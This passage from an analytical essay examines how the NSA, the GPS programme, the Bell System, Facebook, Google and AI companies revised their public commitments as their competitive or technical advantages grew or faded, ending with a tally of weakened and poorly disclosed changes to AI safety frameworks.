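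The United States did partly reverse its secrecy. Talks on closer cooperation with Britain were under way in 1949, but collapsed after the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on their own programme who had spied for the Soviets. In 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, which offered other countries nuclear know-how in return for a promise not to build weapons. The United States restored most of its exchange with Britain in 1958. This gives some support to the view that the monopoly had caused the secrecy, because hiding a method from an ally protects much less once the main enemy has it. But the restoration came only nine years after the first Soviet test, and by then Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb and had something to trade.

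### When Britain got its own bomb

A secret committee of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, partly because they could no longer count on the Americans, and Britain tested one in October 1952. In *Beyond Emboldenment* (2015), the political scientist Mark Bell studied how British foreign policy changed afterwards. He distinguished six ways a state might change its foreign policy after getting nuclear weapons. It might become more aggressive, expand its aims, act more independently of its allies, give weaker allies more support, stand firmer when challenged, or become more willing to compromise.

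Bell compared British policy before and after the mid-1950s, when Britain's bombers first became able to deliver its atomic bombs. He found that Britain then stood firmer against challenges, gave stronger support to its junior allies and acted more independently of the United States. He did not find that it became more aggressive, expansionist or willing to compromise.

Britain was the third country to get the bomb, so Bell's study shows the effect of having a powerful weapon, not of being the only country with one. It is also mostly about conduct rather than stated values. Getting the bomb made Britain more willing to back its commitments to allies, whereas the United States cut back its commitments to Britain in 1946, soon after getting its own. This contrast makes it less likely that the weapon itself caused the American change. More likely explanations are that the United States was the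 only country with the bomb and no longer needed British help to build it.

Britain's new independence also had limits. It had its own bomb by the time it invaded Egypt in 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal, but it still needed American money. The United States refused to support the pound until the British agreed to withdraw, and they gave way within weeks.

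## Code-breaking and satellite navigation: two American government monopolies

The monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and the whole world knew when it ended. Two other American monopolies lasted longer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which President Truman set up in 1952, could for decades read communications that hardly any other country could read. The Air Force ran the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites let anyone with a receiver work out where they are. GPS was less exclusive because Russia completed a similar system in 1995, though it then let that system decay for lack of money.

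Both organizations belong to the Department of Defense, so they share a military culture. Yet the NSA interpreted its duty to protect communications in a way that allowed large exceptions, while the government's promises about GPS became more generous.

### Two duties and the "nobody but us" rule

The NSA has to read foreign communications and protect American ones. In *Nobody But Us*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, Buchanan explains that these duties hardly conflicted in the Second World War. Germany and the United States encrypted their messages with different machines, so the Allies could break the German one while protecting the American one. Today governments, terrorists and ordinary Americans use the same phones and operating systems. If the NSA finds a flaw in Windows and keeps it secret, it can spy on foreigners who use Windows, but anyone else who finds the flaw can spy on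 Americans.

The agency's answer was the "nobody but us" rule, under which it tries to secure communications against every method of interception except those that only the United States can use. Michael Hayden, a former director, gave the example of a flaw that nobody could exploit without "four acres" of supercomputers. He said the agency was "not ethically or legally compelled to try to patch" such a flaw and could use it to keep Americans safe.

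Under this rule, the NSA's duty to protect communications is a conditional pledge, meaning a commitment whose force depends on what rivals can do. The wording of the duty stays the same, but the agency may leave more flaws open as its lead over rivals grows.

The agency also has to judge its own lead, and Buchanan points out that it is hard to establish that no other country could develop the same method. General Groves misjudged the American lead on the atomic bomb by about sixteen years. An agency that overestimates its lead will leave flaws in place that its own rule would require it to fix, and it may not find out until somebody exploits one. Even a discovery that looks unique may not be, as Anthropic and OpenAI learned in 2026 when their models separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

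The United States was ahead in code-breaking long before it needed such a rule. The need arose when everyone began using the same technology, which brought the agency's duties into conflict, and its lead gave it a way to avoid choosing between them.

### The Data Encryption Standard

An early version of this conflict arose in the 1970s, when the National Bureau of Standards wanted a single method for encrypting unclassified government data. IBM submitted the best design and the NSA evaluated it. The result, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), became official in 1977, and banks around the world adopted it.

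The NSA helped indirectly with a set of internal tables in the design, and it persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key (the secret number that protects a message). A shorter key takes less computing power to find. Critics suspected that the agency had also tampered with the tables to give itself a secret way in. IBM couldn't reassure them by explaining its design, because the NSA had asked the company not to discuss some of what it had learned during testing.

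The critics were wrong about the tables. *Data Encryption Standard*, a retrospective by NIST, the bureau's successor, states that the changes almost certainly made DES stronger, because they protected it against attacks that were not publicly known in 1977. But they were right that the key would become too short. At a 1976 workshop, most participants thought that a key-finding machine would cost $10 million to $12 million. In 1998 a civil liberties group built one for about $130,000.

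So the NSA helped remove weaknesses that a clever opponent might have found, and left one that only an organization with a lot of computing power could exploit. In the 1970s that mostly meant the NSA. This result fits the "nobody but us" rule, although that does not prove anyone intended it.

Some evidence supports a more innocent explanation. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) that the NSA had not tampered with the design and that IBM had made the important decisions. The NSA had also recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds. Richard George, who helped evaluate DES for the agency, said in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that "it had to be as good as advertised" because American banks and the American government were going to use it. He added that nobody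 had expected DES to last as long as it did.

The agency's internal debate was more mixed. Some officials opposed helping at all, but those who won argued that protecting American communications mattered more in the long run than reading an enemy's. Officials then discussed how to limit the damage to code-breaking, and one attraction of a single influential standard was that it might drive out competing designs. The key length was a compromise. This is compatible with the Senate committee's findings, since IBM could have freely agreed to a key length that also suited the NSA.

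Meanwhile, the agency was losing its near-monopoly on knowledge of cryptography. Researchers at Stanford and MIT published important new methods in 1976 and 1977. The NSA's new director, Bobby Inman, first tried to get a law that would let a government board restrict sensitive publications for up to five years. When that failed, he negotiated a voluntary system in which researchers could submit papers for review before publication, and the reviewers asked for few changes. The agency therefore sought more control as others caught up, much as the second view would predict, and settled for less only because it couldn't get the law it wanted.

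### A company that spies owned

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it in 1970 for about $5.75 million. The company sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to the rest, according to the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a Washington Post investigation based on the agencies' classified histories. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded had been encrypted on Crypto AG machines.

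The NSA played a leading part in designing these machines, but it broke no promise to the customers, because it had never promised to protect foreign governments. Crypto AG did break a promise, since it sold secrecy. Most of its staff believed in the product. Hans Buehler, a salesman who knew nothing of the arrangement, spent nine months in an Iranian prison after Iran became suspicious. One engineer apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission, and the company fired him. This is an extreme form of decoupling, since the owners needed employees who sincerely believed in the public commitment.

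Inman, who directed the NSA in the late 1970s, later said he had "zero" qualms. Many of the Germans, despite having the same access to the machines, objected when the Americans insisted on selling rigged ones to allies, including Spain, Italy, Greece and Turkey. One BND official complained that for the Americans "in the world of intelligence there were no friends". In 1993, with the Cold War over and Buehler's arrest attracting publicity, the BND agreed to sell its share to the CIA for $17 million. It seems to have left mainly because it feared exposure. The CIA kept the company until 2018.

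The secret also spread further than "nobody but us" suggests. According to the CIA's history, as many as five or six countries may have read the customers' messages. The Swiss foreign intelligence service learned in 1993 who owned the company and later, with American consent, obtained lasting access to the technical information it needed to read messages too.

After journalists revealed this arrangement, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, a Swiss parliamentary committee, investigated it. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), concluded that Swiss law had allowed the service to work with a foreign agency in this way, but that the service should have told its ministers. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates and comments on the findings, adds that initially only the service's head and at most two other employees knew. No defence minister learned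 the truth until August 2019, so the policy had evidently been legal for 26 years without any elected minister approving it.

### When others got in

In the 1990s the American government tried publicly to make companies adopt encryption that only it could get around, but failed. Buchanan writes that the NSA then appears to have pursued the same aim in secret, with a programme that came to cost more than $250 million a year. As part of it, the agency went well beyond leaving existing flaws alone and put a hidden weakness into a technical standard that NIST published. It relied on the government's reputation for trustworthy standards to get companies to use it.

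At the same time, NIST was choosing a successor to DES through an open international competition, partly so that nobody would suspect a backdoor. The NSA was the sole editor of the weakened standard. NIST's conduct in the two cases suggests that how openly an institution works can matter more than which institution it is.

The weakness did not remain exclusive. Juniper, an American company whose customers included the US government and NATO, sold equipment containing it. Many experts assume that the NSA was behind this, though Juniper denies acting at its direction. In 2012 an unknown party, probably a foreign intelligence service, took over the weakness for its own use. If the usual account is right, the NSA had exposed communications it was supposed to protect.

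A second, more public failure came in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One of them exploited a Windows flaw that the agency had reportedly kept secret for five years. Some employees had understood the danger. One told reporters that the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable if the tool got into the wrong hands, and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite".

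Once the tool was no longer exclusive, somebody, probably the NSA, warned Microsoft, and the company released a patch. But other hackers adapted the tool and infected hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch, forcing parts of Britain's National Health Service to shut down. If the NSA sent the warning, it followed its rule, but the rule didn't protect the hospitals. Buchanan finds it hard to evaluate the original decision to keep the flaw secret, because outsiders don't know how valuable the intelligence was.

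### Deciding which flaws to disclose

By then several departments decided together whether to report a flaw or keep it, through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The Obama administration had set it up, but the public knew little about how it worked until the Trump administration released the procedure's charter in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to growing concern about hoarded flaws after the government lost control of its tools.

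Under the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), officials should give priority to the public's interest in security and disclose flaws unless there is a "demonstrable" and overriding interest in using them. They still consider how likely an opponent is to find the same flaw, so the idea behind "nobody but us" remains one consideration among several. The NSA runs the secretariat but no longer decides alone. Rob Joyce, the White House official responsible for the process, defended keeping some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017).

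The first view predicts that an organization will become more careful once it loses its advantage, and the charter's timing is consistent with that. In January 2020 the NSA also reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft and, unusually, let the company credit the agency publicly. But the Obama White House had already stated a general preference for reporting flaws in American software, so the leaks may have changed what the government published more than how it handled flaws. Outsiders can't tell, because they don't know how many flaws the government keeps secret.

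The opposite could also happen, because an agency that loses one exclusive method may rely more heavily on those it has left. Buchanan argues that as ordinary products become harder to spy on, intelligence agencies have more incentive to break into individual devices.

### The case that nothing changed

Defenders of the NSA can argue that all this was lawful and consistent with its charter from the start. Reading foreign communications was one of the agency's two duties, and nobody had promised that protection would always come first. The protective duty was also narrower than critics often assume. A directive that President Carter signed in 1977 made the NSA responsible for protecting information related to national security and the Commerce Department responsible for other sensitive information. On this account, the agency never promised to fix every flaw in the software that ordinary Americans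 use, and it did not abandon an earlier, stricter reading of its duty.

This is a good answer to the charge that the agency betrayed its stated values. It also weakens the case that exclusive access changed them, because there is no clear earlier period when the NSA reported everything it found. The record from DES onwards suggests that the agency was always trying to serve both duties at once.

The defence is less convincing where the government's own systems were at risk, as they were with both Juniper and Windows, because protecting those was plainly part of the agency's job. It also doesn't cover the weakened standard very well, since permission to leave a flaw alone does not obviously include permission to plant one in a standard that another agency publishes as sound. Even a lawful and consistent reading can depend on exclusivity. Unless the agency believed that nobody else could exploit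 a flaw, it would have had no good argument that leaving it open was compatible with protecting Americans.

### How GPS opened up

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Two weeks later, the Reagan administration announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS once it was ready. The system's designers had already planned a civilian signal, so the administration was largely promising what the government already intended to do. It did not specify how accurate the signal would be.

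From 1990 the military made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, a practice called Selective Availability, so that enemies couldn't use it to aim weapons. Civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres, while the military kept a better, encrypted signal for itself. The 1983 promise of "access" guaranteed so little that this didn't break it. The military turned Selective Availability off during the Gulf War, when it was short of military receivers and many American troops were using civilian ones.

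The government then made its promise more specific. In 1994 it told the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, that it intended to provide the civilian signal worldwide without charging users, and to give at least six years' notice before ending it. In 1996 President Clinton announced that the government would stop degrading the signal within a decade. It did so early, on the night of 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), Clinton said civilian users would be able to find their position up to ten times more accurately. Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000) put the expected error at 12 metres or less 95 percent of the time.

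Civilian demand was an important reason the government stopped degrading the GPS signal. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) counted more than four million users and projected that the market would grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion in three years. Degrading the signal was also achieving less, because the Coast Guard was broadcasting corrections that removed much of the error near American coasts. The military had meanwhile developed a way to deny the signal to an enemy in one region without affecting everyone else, and This Day in Tech History's *GPS Gets Less Selective* gives this as the reason the degradation ended early.

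Europe's planned rival system, Galileo, probably mattered too, but how much is unclear. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected theories circulating at the time. One was that Clinton wanted to undercut "those upstart Europeans", and another that he was helping Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign. The European Commission formally proposed Galileo only in 1999, three years after Clinton had promised to end Selective Availability, so the proposal can't explain that promise, though it might explain why he acted six years before the deadline. If he hoped to make Galileo seem unnecessary, he failed, because the Europeans built it anyway and opened its first services in 2016.

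The Defense Department had already promised not to degrade the civilian signal in this way. In 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to do so.

### Why the two monopolies went different ways

Anyone at a known location could measure the error in the GPS signal, so a surveyor or an airline would have noticed within minutes if the government had gone back on its announcement of May 2000. With code-breaking, outsiders couldn't see that the NSA had left a flaw open, and the people it put at risk usually didn't know they had reason to complain. The agency answered to a few officials and legislators, most of whom valued the intelligence.

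The beneficiaries of openness also differed. Millions of people, and an industry that expected to earn $16 billion a year, wanted a better civilian signal. Repairing a flaw also benefits millions of people, but it only slightly reduces each person's chance of a break-in that they may never hear about.

Secrecy and weak public pressure probably reinforced each other, but I think the cost of keeping the promise mattered most.

 

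The military could share GPS without losing its advantage, because a satellite signal does not run out when more people use it and every new user made the world more dependent on an American system. But a secret software flaw loses most of its value to the NSA as soon as the company repairs it, so the agency had to choose between keeping its advantage and protecting everyone else.

Each organization's behavior varied with its incentives. The NSA helped strengthen the internal tables of DES, which the US government and American banks were going to use. The Air Force was generous with the civilian signal but never opened the encrypted military one.

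## Companies that outgrew their rivals: the Bell System, Facebook and Google

Companies differ from the NSA and the Air Force because their customers can leave, at least at first. The Bell System, Facebook and Google all stated their purpose while they still had serious rivals, then outgrew those rivals. None had exclusive access in the strict sense, since other people also knew how to build telephones, social networks and search engines. But all three gained market dominance and kept it long enough for us to compare their promises before and after.

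### What "universal service" meant in 1907

AT&T and its local companies, together called the Bell System, ran most American telephones until the government broke the system up in 1984. AT&T defended its monopoly in the name of "universal service", which most people now take to mean an affordable telephone in every home. Mueller (1994) argues in *Universal Service in Telephone History* that the phrase originally meant something else.

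Bell's basic patents kept rivals out until they expired in 1893 and 1894. By 1895, after eighteen years of monopoly, the United States had about 252,000 telephones. Nine in ten users were businesses, and 97 percent of incorporated places with fewer than 2,500 people had no telephone exchange. Thousands of independent companies then entered the market, starting mostly in towns that Bell had ignored. Bell and the independents refused to connect their competing networks, so in many cities a shop had to subscribe to both if it wanted every customer to be able to call.

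A telephone network became more valuable as more people joined, so Bell and its rivals raced to sign up small towns and farmers. Bell sometimes gave service away to keep subscribers. By 1920 there were 13.4 million telephones, and 39 percent of farms had one, compared with 30 percent of all households.

Theodore Vail, who had just returned as AT&T's president, introduced "universal service" in the company's 1907 annual report, when independent companies had 49 percent of the country's telephones. He argued that a telephone was useful only if it could reach all the others, and that this required a single network under one company's control. The 1910 report called for a system that was "universal, interdependent and intercommunicating". AT&T could have come close to this by connecting with its rivals, but Vail thought it unfair to let smaller companies share the benefits of Bell's larger network.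 He was willing to accept regulation of Bell's prices and service as part of a system run by one company.

Mueller concludes that Vail was promising to connect everyone who had a telephone, not to give everyone a telephone. Vail's conduct supports this. In 1908 he told Bell's local companies to leave "more or less unremunerative" areas to independents that would connect to Bell under licence. But according to the 1910 report, "some sort of a connection" to the system should be within everyone's reach. Mueller points out that this is too vague to be a commitment, though some readers probably took it as a promise of wider access.

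AT&T made a firmer promise in the Kingsbury Commitment of December 1913, agreeing to stop buying competing telephone companies and to connect independents to its long-distance lines. The terms excluded exchanges within fifty miles of each other, and Mueller found no evidence that any independent made use of them. Many telephone users were by then tired of having two systems, and the arrangement ended in 1921 when Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law.

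So AT&T's monopoly helped it keep its 1907 promise, in the sense Vail mostly intended, much as governing without coalition partners helps political parties keep theirs.

### A more generous reading in 1975

Around 1970, when about 85 percent of households already had a telephone, regulators began deliberately using long-distance charges to hold down household telephone bills. The Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against AT&T in 1974, and the following year MCI began selling a long-distance service that threatened the income that kept those bills low.

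AT&T hired Eugene Rostow, who had led a presidential task force on communications, to make its case to Congress. In a November 1975 report, he argued that the Communications Act of 1934 had given the telephone monopoly a mandate to provide universal service. In 1976 AT&T lobbied hard for a bill to protect the monopoly and made "universal service" its slogan.

Mueller calls the claim about the 1934 Act specious. The phrase "universal service" does not appear in the Act, and Sam Rayburn, its sponsor in the House, told Congress that it left existing law unchanged. This is good evidence that the Act did not establish a policy of subsidies, but Mueller is a little too dismissive of its opening section, which he regards as boilerplate. Congress stated there that the Act's purpose was to make communications available "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States", so AT&T was exaggerating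 an aspiration that Congress did have.

Mueller also disagrees with much of the earlier history. He thinks the refusal to connect networks drove both Bell and its competitors to expand, and that rising incomes explain most of the remaining growth in telephone service. A federal investigation in 1939 treated the years of competition as wasteful, and later scholars, including Gerald Brock and David Gabel, saw the refusal to connect as an abuse of competitors. The conventional account credits regulated monopoly and its subsidies with bringing telephones to 92 percent of homes, but Mueller notes that local telephone charges doubled after 1982 with almost no effect on how many households had service. Rural service also declined once competition ended, though the Great Depression makes that hard to interpret.

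This dispute is mainly about why telephones spread. Even if the conventional account is right about that, AT&T gave its old slogan a new meaning when it needed Congress's help. The new meaning was more demanding for the company than the old one, which is unusual for a reinterpretation. The third view explains this best, because AT&T was now addressing a Congress that was deciding whether to protect its monopoly. But AT&T needed to win over Congress because competitors had returned.

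### Facebook's promise not to track people

Facebook opened in 2004 as a network for college students. In 2006 its main rival, MySpace, had 100 million users to Facebook's 12 million, but MySpace had a reputation for being unsafe, and Facebook offered stricter privacy. Srinivasan argues in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019) that stricter privacy helped Facebook win, and that the company withdrew its privacy promises once users had nowhere else to go.

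Srinivasan concentrates on tracking, which means recording what people do on other companies' websites. Facebook could do this by getting those websites to install a piece of its code. The code contacted Facebook whenever someone opened a page, and Facebook identified the person using cookies (small files stored on their computer).

| Date | What Facebook told users | What happened |
|---|---|---|
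| 2004 | "We do not and will not use cookies to collect private information" | The promise appeared in a short privacy policy |
| November 2007 | Its new Beacon service would tell friends what users did on partner sites, unless they declined | A researcher showed that Facebook received the data even when users declined; it apologized and later closed Beacon |
| February 2009 | Users could vote on changes to its privacy policy | A vote was binding only if 30 percent of users took part |
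| 2010–2011 | It did not use data from "Like" buttons on other sites to target advertising | Researchers showed that the buttons identified people who had not clicked them, including some who had logged out |
| December 2012 | It proposed to abolish the votes | 88 percent of about 589,000 voters objected, but turnout was far too low to bind the company |
| June 2014 | It would use people's activity on other sites and apps to target advertising | It went ahead |

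Srinivasan's best evidence is that Facebook retreated over Beacon in 2007, when MySpace had twice as many users, but not in 2014, when it tried something similar with over a billion users and most of its early rivals gone. In the same month as Facebook's 2014 announcement, Google said it would close its own social network, Orkut.

The earlier dates fit less well. Srinivasan also quotes the cookie passages from the February 2006 and September 2007 privacy policies, and neither contains the sentence beginning "We do not and will not". Facebook therefore seems to have dropped its clearest written commitment when it was still much smaller than MySpace, although its staff kept giving similar assurances for years. It also acted against those assurances in 2007, when it still had strong competitors. Competition apparently limited what Facebook did openly more than what it did out of users' sight.

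Ending user votes was the clearest change Facebook made to a stated commitment after it became dominant. But Facebook followed its own rules, which by then required about 300 million people to vote. Some users complained that it had not told them about the vote or how to take part. This was drift in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, because a promise that was barely achievable when the network was smaller had become nearly worthless as Facebook grew.

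Facebook's 2004 sentence was specific enough for a researcher to check, so it counts as a commitment whether or not many users noticed it. In Digitopoly's *Are broken promises an antitrust violation?* (2019), though, an economics blogger who had been an early user recalled not reading the company's statements as promises. A commentator in BloombergQuint's *Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Privacy* described Srinivasan's history as selective but not inaccurate, which seems fair.

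### Whether advertising explains the change

Facebook has always been free to use and earns nearly all its income from advertising. Advertisers pay more to reach people who are likely to buy, and tracking helps find those people. Facebook would therefore have wanted to track its users with or without competitors. Smaller companies also wanted to track people. Srinivasan describes one, Seevast, that paid websites to let it follow their visitors.

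Facebook also sold shares to the public in May 2012, and they lost about half their value within four months. Pressure from new shareholders for more advertising revenue could explain both the end of the votes and the open tracking that followed. Beacon may also have failed for a reason unrelated to competition. It told people's friends what they had bought, which made it much more visible than the 2014 change.

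This explains why Facebook wanted to track people, but not why it spent years denying that it used the data for advertising. Advertisers already wanted better targeting in 2007, and Facebook wasn't short of money. It made a profit of $606 million in 2010 on revenue of nearly $2 billion. Most plausibly, advertising gave Facebook a reason to track people, and dominance made it less risky to admit doing so. Pressure from shareholders may have mattered as much as dominance, but the two arrived at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

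The law also disciplined Facebook. In 2011 the company settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer and competition law, that it had deceived users about privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. So a dominant company can still face a penalty for breaking its commitments, though in this case the penalty came years later.

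### The 2025 ruling in FTC v. Meta

The FTC also brought an antitrust case, claiming that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had kept a monopoly by buying two potential rivals, Instagram and WhatsApp. The US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in November 2025, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Judge James Boasberg found that Facebook and Instagram now compete with TikTok and YouTube. Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook looking at posts from friends, and most of it watching videos.

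The law under which the FTC sued applies only to current or imminent violations, so the FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopoly at the time of the trial. The court did not decide whether Facebook had been one in 2012, when it ended the votes, or in 2014, when it announced the tracking, so the ruling does not reject Srinivasan's history.

Some of the court's findings bear on the argument about advertising. The FTC pointed to Meta's high profits as a sign of monopoly, and Boasberg replied that they might come from technology that matches advertisements to the right people. Meta expected most of its revenue growth to come from making advertisements more relevant. But that depends partly on knowing a great deal about users, so these findings don't show that Meta could have earned the same profits while keeping its old promise.

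The court also rejected the claim that Meta's apps had got worse. It found it impossible to believe that people would prefer the versions from ten years earlier, but did not decide whether more competition would have made the apps even better.

Facebook faced strong competition again after TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018. According to the court, Meta responded by copying TikTok's short videos. It didn't restore the user votes or the promise of 2004. As with New York's garages, competition rewarded whatever kept customers, and users were apparently no longer choosing between platforms based on privacy.

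The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would appeal Meta's win in the monopoly case (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026), and in October it urged the appeals court to revive the suit (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). Facebook users are pursuing a separate appeal that is closer to Srinivasan's argument. They claim that a monopoly allowed the company to take their personal data without paying for it (MediaPost, *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims*, 2026).

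### Google and advertising

Before they founded Google, Sergey Brin and Larry Page predicted in a 1998 paper about their prototype search engine at Stanford University that advertising-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". The prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They wrote that a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

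Google began selling advertisements in 2000, when it was one of several search engines and had little other income. Its founders had changed their minds, but Google had not broken a promise, because their earlier warning about advertising was in an academic paper and didn't commit the company to anything. The change also came years before Google was dominant, so dominance can't have caused it, and the need for money is a much better explanation.

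Google did make a commitment in 2004, when it first sold shares to the public. Brin and Page told investors that its search results were "unbiased and objective", that nobody could pay to appear in them, and that it clearly labelled its advertisements.

Twenty years later, in August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. Google handled about 90 percent of American searches. It sells text advertisements by auction, but it can adjust the rules to make the winners pay more. Mehta found that Google had raised prices this way without considering what its rivals charged. It did so in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal price fluctuations in the auction.

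The evidence on quality is more mixed. In 2020 Google studied what would happen if it made its search results significantly worse, and concluded that it would not lose search revenue. Mehta treated this as a sign of monopoly power, since a company with serious competitors would expect to lose users. But the study doesn't show that Google actually made its results worse, and Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine in the industry and had kept improving it.

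All of this concerns Google's conduct rather than its stated values. Google had never promised to take its rivals' prices into account, and the ruling did not find that it had sold places in its unpaid results. Advertisers might reasonably feel cheated by price increases designed to escape notice, but those increases did not break Google's 2004 commitment.

In September 2025 Mehta restricted Google's exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some data with competitors, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, they jointly asked the court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026.

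### Applying the four tests

| Test | Bell System | Facebook | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the change follow the advantage? | No. The new reading came in 1975, when the monopoly was under threat | Partly. Written promise dropped by 2006; votes ended in 2012 | No for selling advertisements; yes for ignoring rivals' prices |
| Was it larger where the advantage was larger? | No. AT&T claimed a broader duty as its position weakened | Roughly, for what it did openly | Unclear |
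| Did it reverse when the advantage ended? | No. Congress wrote the broader meaning into law in 1996 | No, despite competition from TikTok | Too early to tell |
| Did similar firms without the advantage change too? | No good comparison | Yes. Smaller advertising companies also tracked people | Yes. Other search engines also sold advertisements |
| View the case favours | Third, with competition as the trigger | First for open tracking, with advertising as the motive | Second for selling advertisements, first for later pricing |

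The Bell System lacks a good comparison because the telephone companies most like it were European state monopolies. Mueller notes that they also claimed to stand for universal service when competition threatened them in the 1980s, even though far fewer of their countries' citizens had telephones. This is further evidence that monopolies talk about public service when they need political protection, but it doesn't show what a company without a monopoly would have done.

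The Facebook case best supports the view that advantage weakens a company's commitments, but Facebook's advantage mostly affected when it was willing to be open about its conduct. Google's 2025 decision to drop its pledge not to build AI for weapons is harder to attribute to dominance, because Google had close rivals in AI.

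## How AI companies' written commitments have changed

AI companies have revised their safety frameworks repeatedly since 2023, and outsiders have kept copies of most versions, so the changes can be counted. Because the leading companies were usually only months ahead of one another in this period, their frameworks are better evidence of how commitments change in a close race than of how they change once a company's rivals can't catch up.

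### Comparing the frameworks commitment by commitment

Zhu recorded 710 commitments in twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. The count includes any statement that a company will do something, or only that it "may".

One of Microsoft's commitments shows how the method works. In its first framework, Microsoft promised to discuss how to improve the document every six months. In the 2026 version, it promises to do so at least every twelve months. Zhu matched the two passages, judged the change material because it altered when Microsoft has to act, and coded it as a weakening. Zhu then read Microsoft's own list of changes, which mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would learn from this that the schedule had changed but not that reviews had become less frequent, so Zhu coded the change as partially announced.

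Two of the coding rules push the results towards weakening. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if a company made it stricter in one respect and looser in another. Zhu also grouped weakenings with removals and with commitments that a company had moved to a companion document or reduced to a recommendation.

### What the companies changed

Companies materially changed 306 existing commitments. They weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, or 75 percent (95 percent confidence interval 70 to 80). Most of the changes were weakenings in nine of the twelve pairs. The share falls to 70 percent without the changes that both weakened and strengthened a commitment.

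These percentages are shares of the changes, not of all the commitments. By a rough count from Zhu's figures, companies weakened about 43 percent of the commitments in their earlier versions, strengthened 14 percent and left 43 percent materially unchanged. They also added 173 new commitments, which the 75 percent leaves out. Additions and strengthenings together slightly outnumber weakenings, so the frameworks didn't simply shrink. But a new commitment can be trivial or optional, so these counts don't show that the frameworks became stricter overall.

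The count also gives every change equal weight, though some matter much more than the change to Microsoft's review schedule. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models outgrew its ability to follow its safety procedures. The October 2024 version said that if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Until 2026, the company retained a narrower promise to pause training.

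Several companies replaced numerical criteria with judgments. In the early 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model crossed the threshold for accelerating AI research if it had been used, or could be used, to speed up progress substantially compared with 2020–2024, for example by doubling its pace. Later that year, DeepMind replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates" and removed the example. It also stopped counting models that could be used this way, so the threshold now applies only after someone has used a model to do it. xAI had said it would deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. In June 2026, it replaced this limit with a general process for deciding whether each risk is acceptable.

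Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered models that matched or exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced ones. In March, Meta replaced the file without giving it a new version number and deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered a Meta model that only equalled its rivals' best. The promise now depends on Meta's position in an unusual way, because it binds the company only if it is ahead.

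### What the companies told their readers

xAI published no account of any of its revisions. The other six companies explained theirs in some form, and Zhu checked 392 material changes, including additions, against what they had said.

| How the company described the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Announced: a reader would learn what changed and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Partially announced: it mentioned the subject but not the direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
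| Silent: it did not mention the change | 118 | 30% |

Companies failed to identify 64 percent of the changes on the strict reading, which counts partial announcements as silence, and 30 percent on the lenient reading. The strict rate fell to 49 percent when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it.

Long explanations didn't help much in identifying what had changed. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its largest revision, version 3.0 of February 2026, but failed to identify 67 percent of the changes on the strict reading. DeepMind's 358-word account of its April 2026 revision omitted 48 percent. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to identify more of them, although Microsoft's six-item list omitted 86 percent.

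The most complete form of disclosure is a redline, which marks every edit. Anthropic was the only company to publish redlines, though not for version 3.0. Zhu traced one of its redlined revisions and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's accompanying prose left out two. California's requirement to justify changes took effect in January 2026 and does not seem to have helped yet. The strict rate was 60 percent in the three revisions before that date and 67 percent in the five after it.

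### Whether companies hide the bad news

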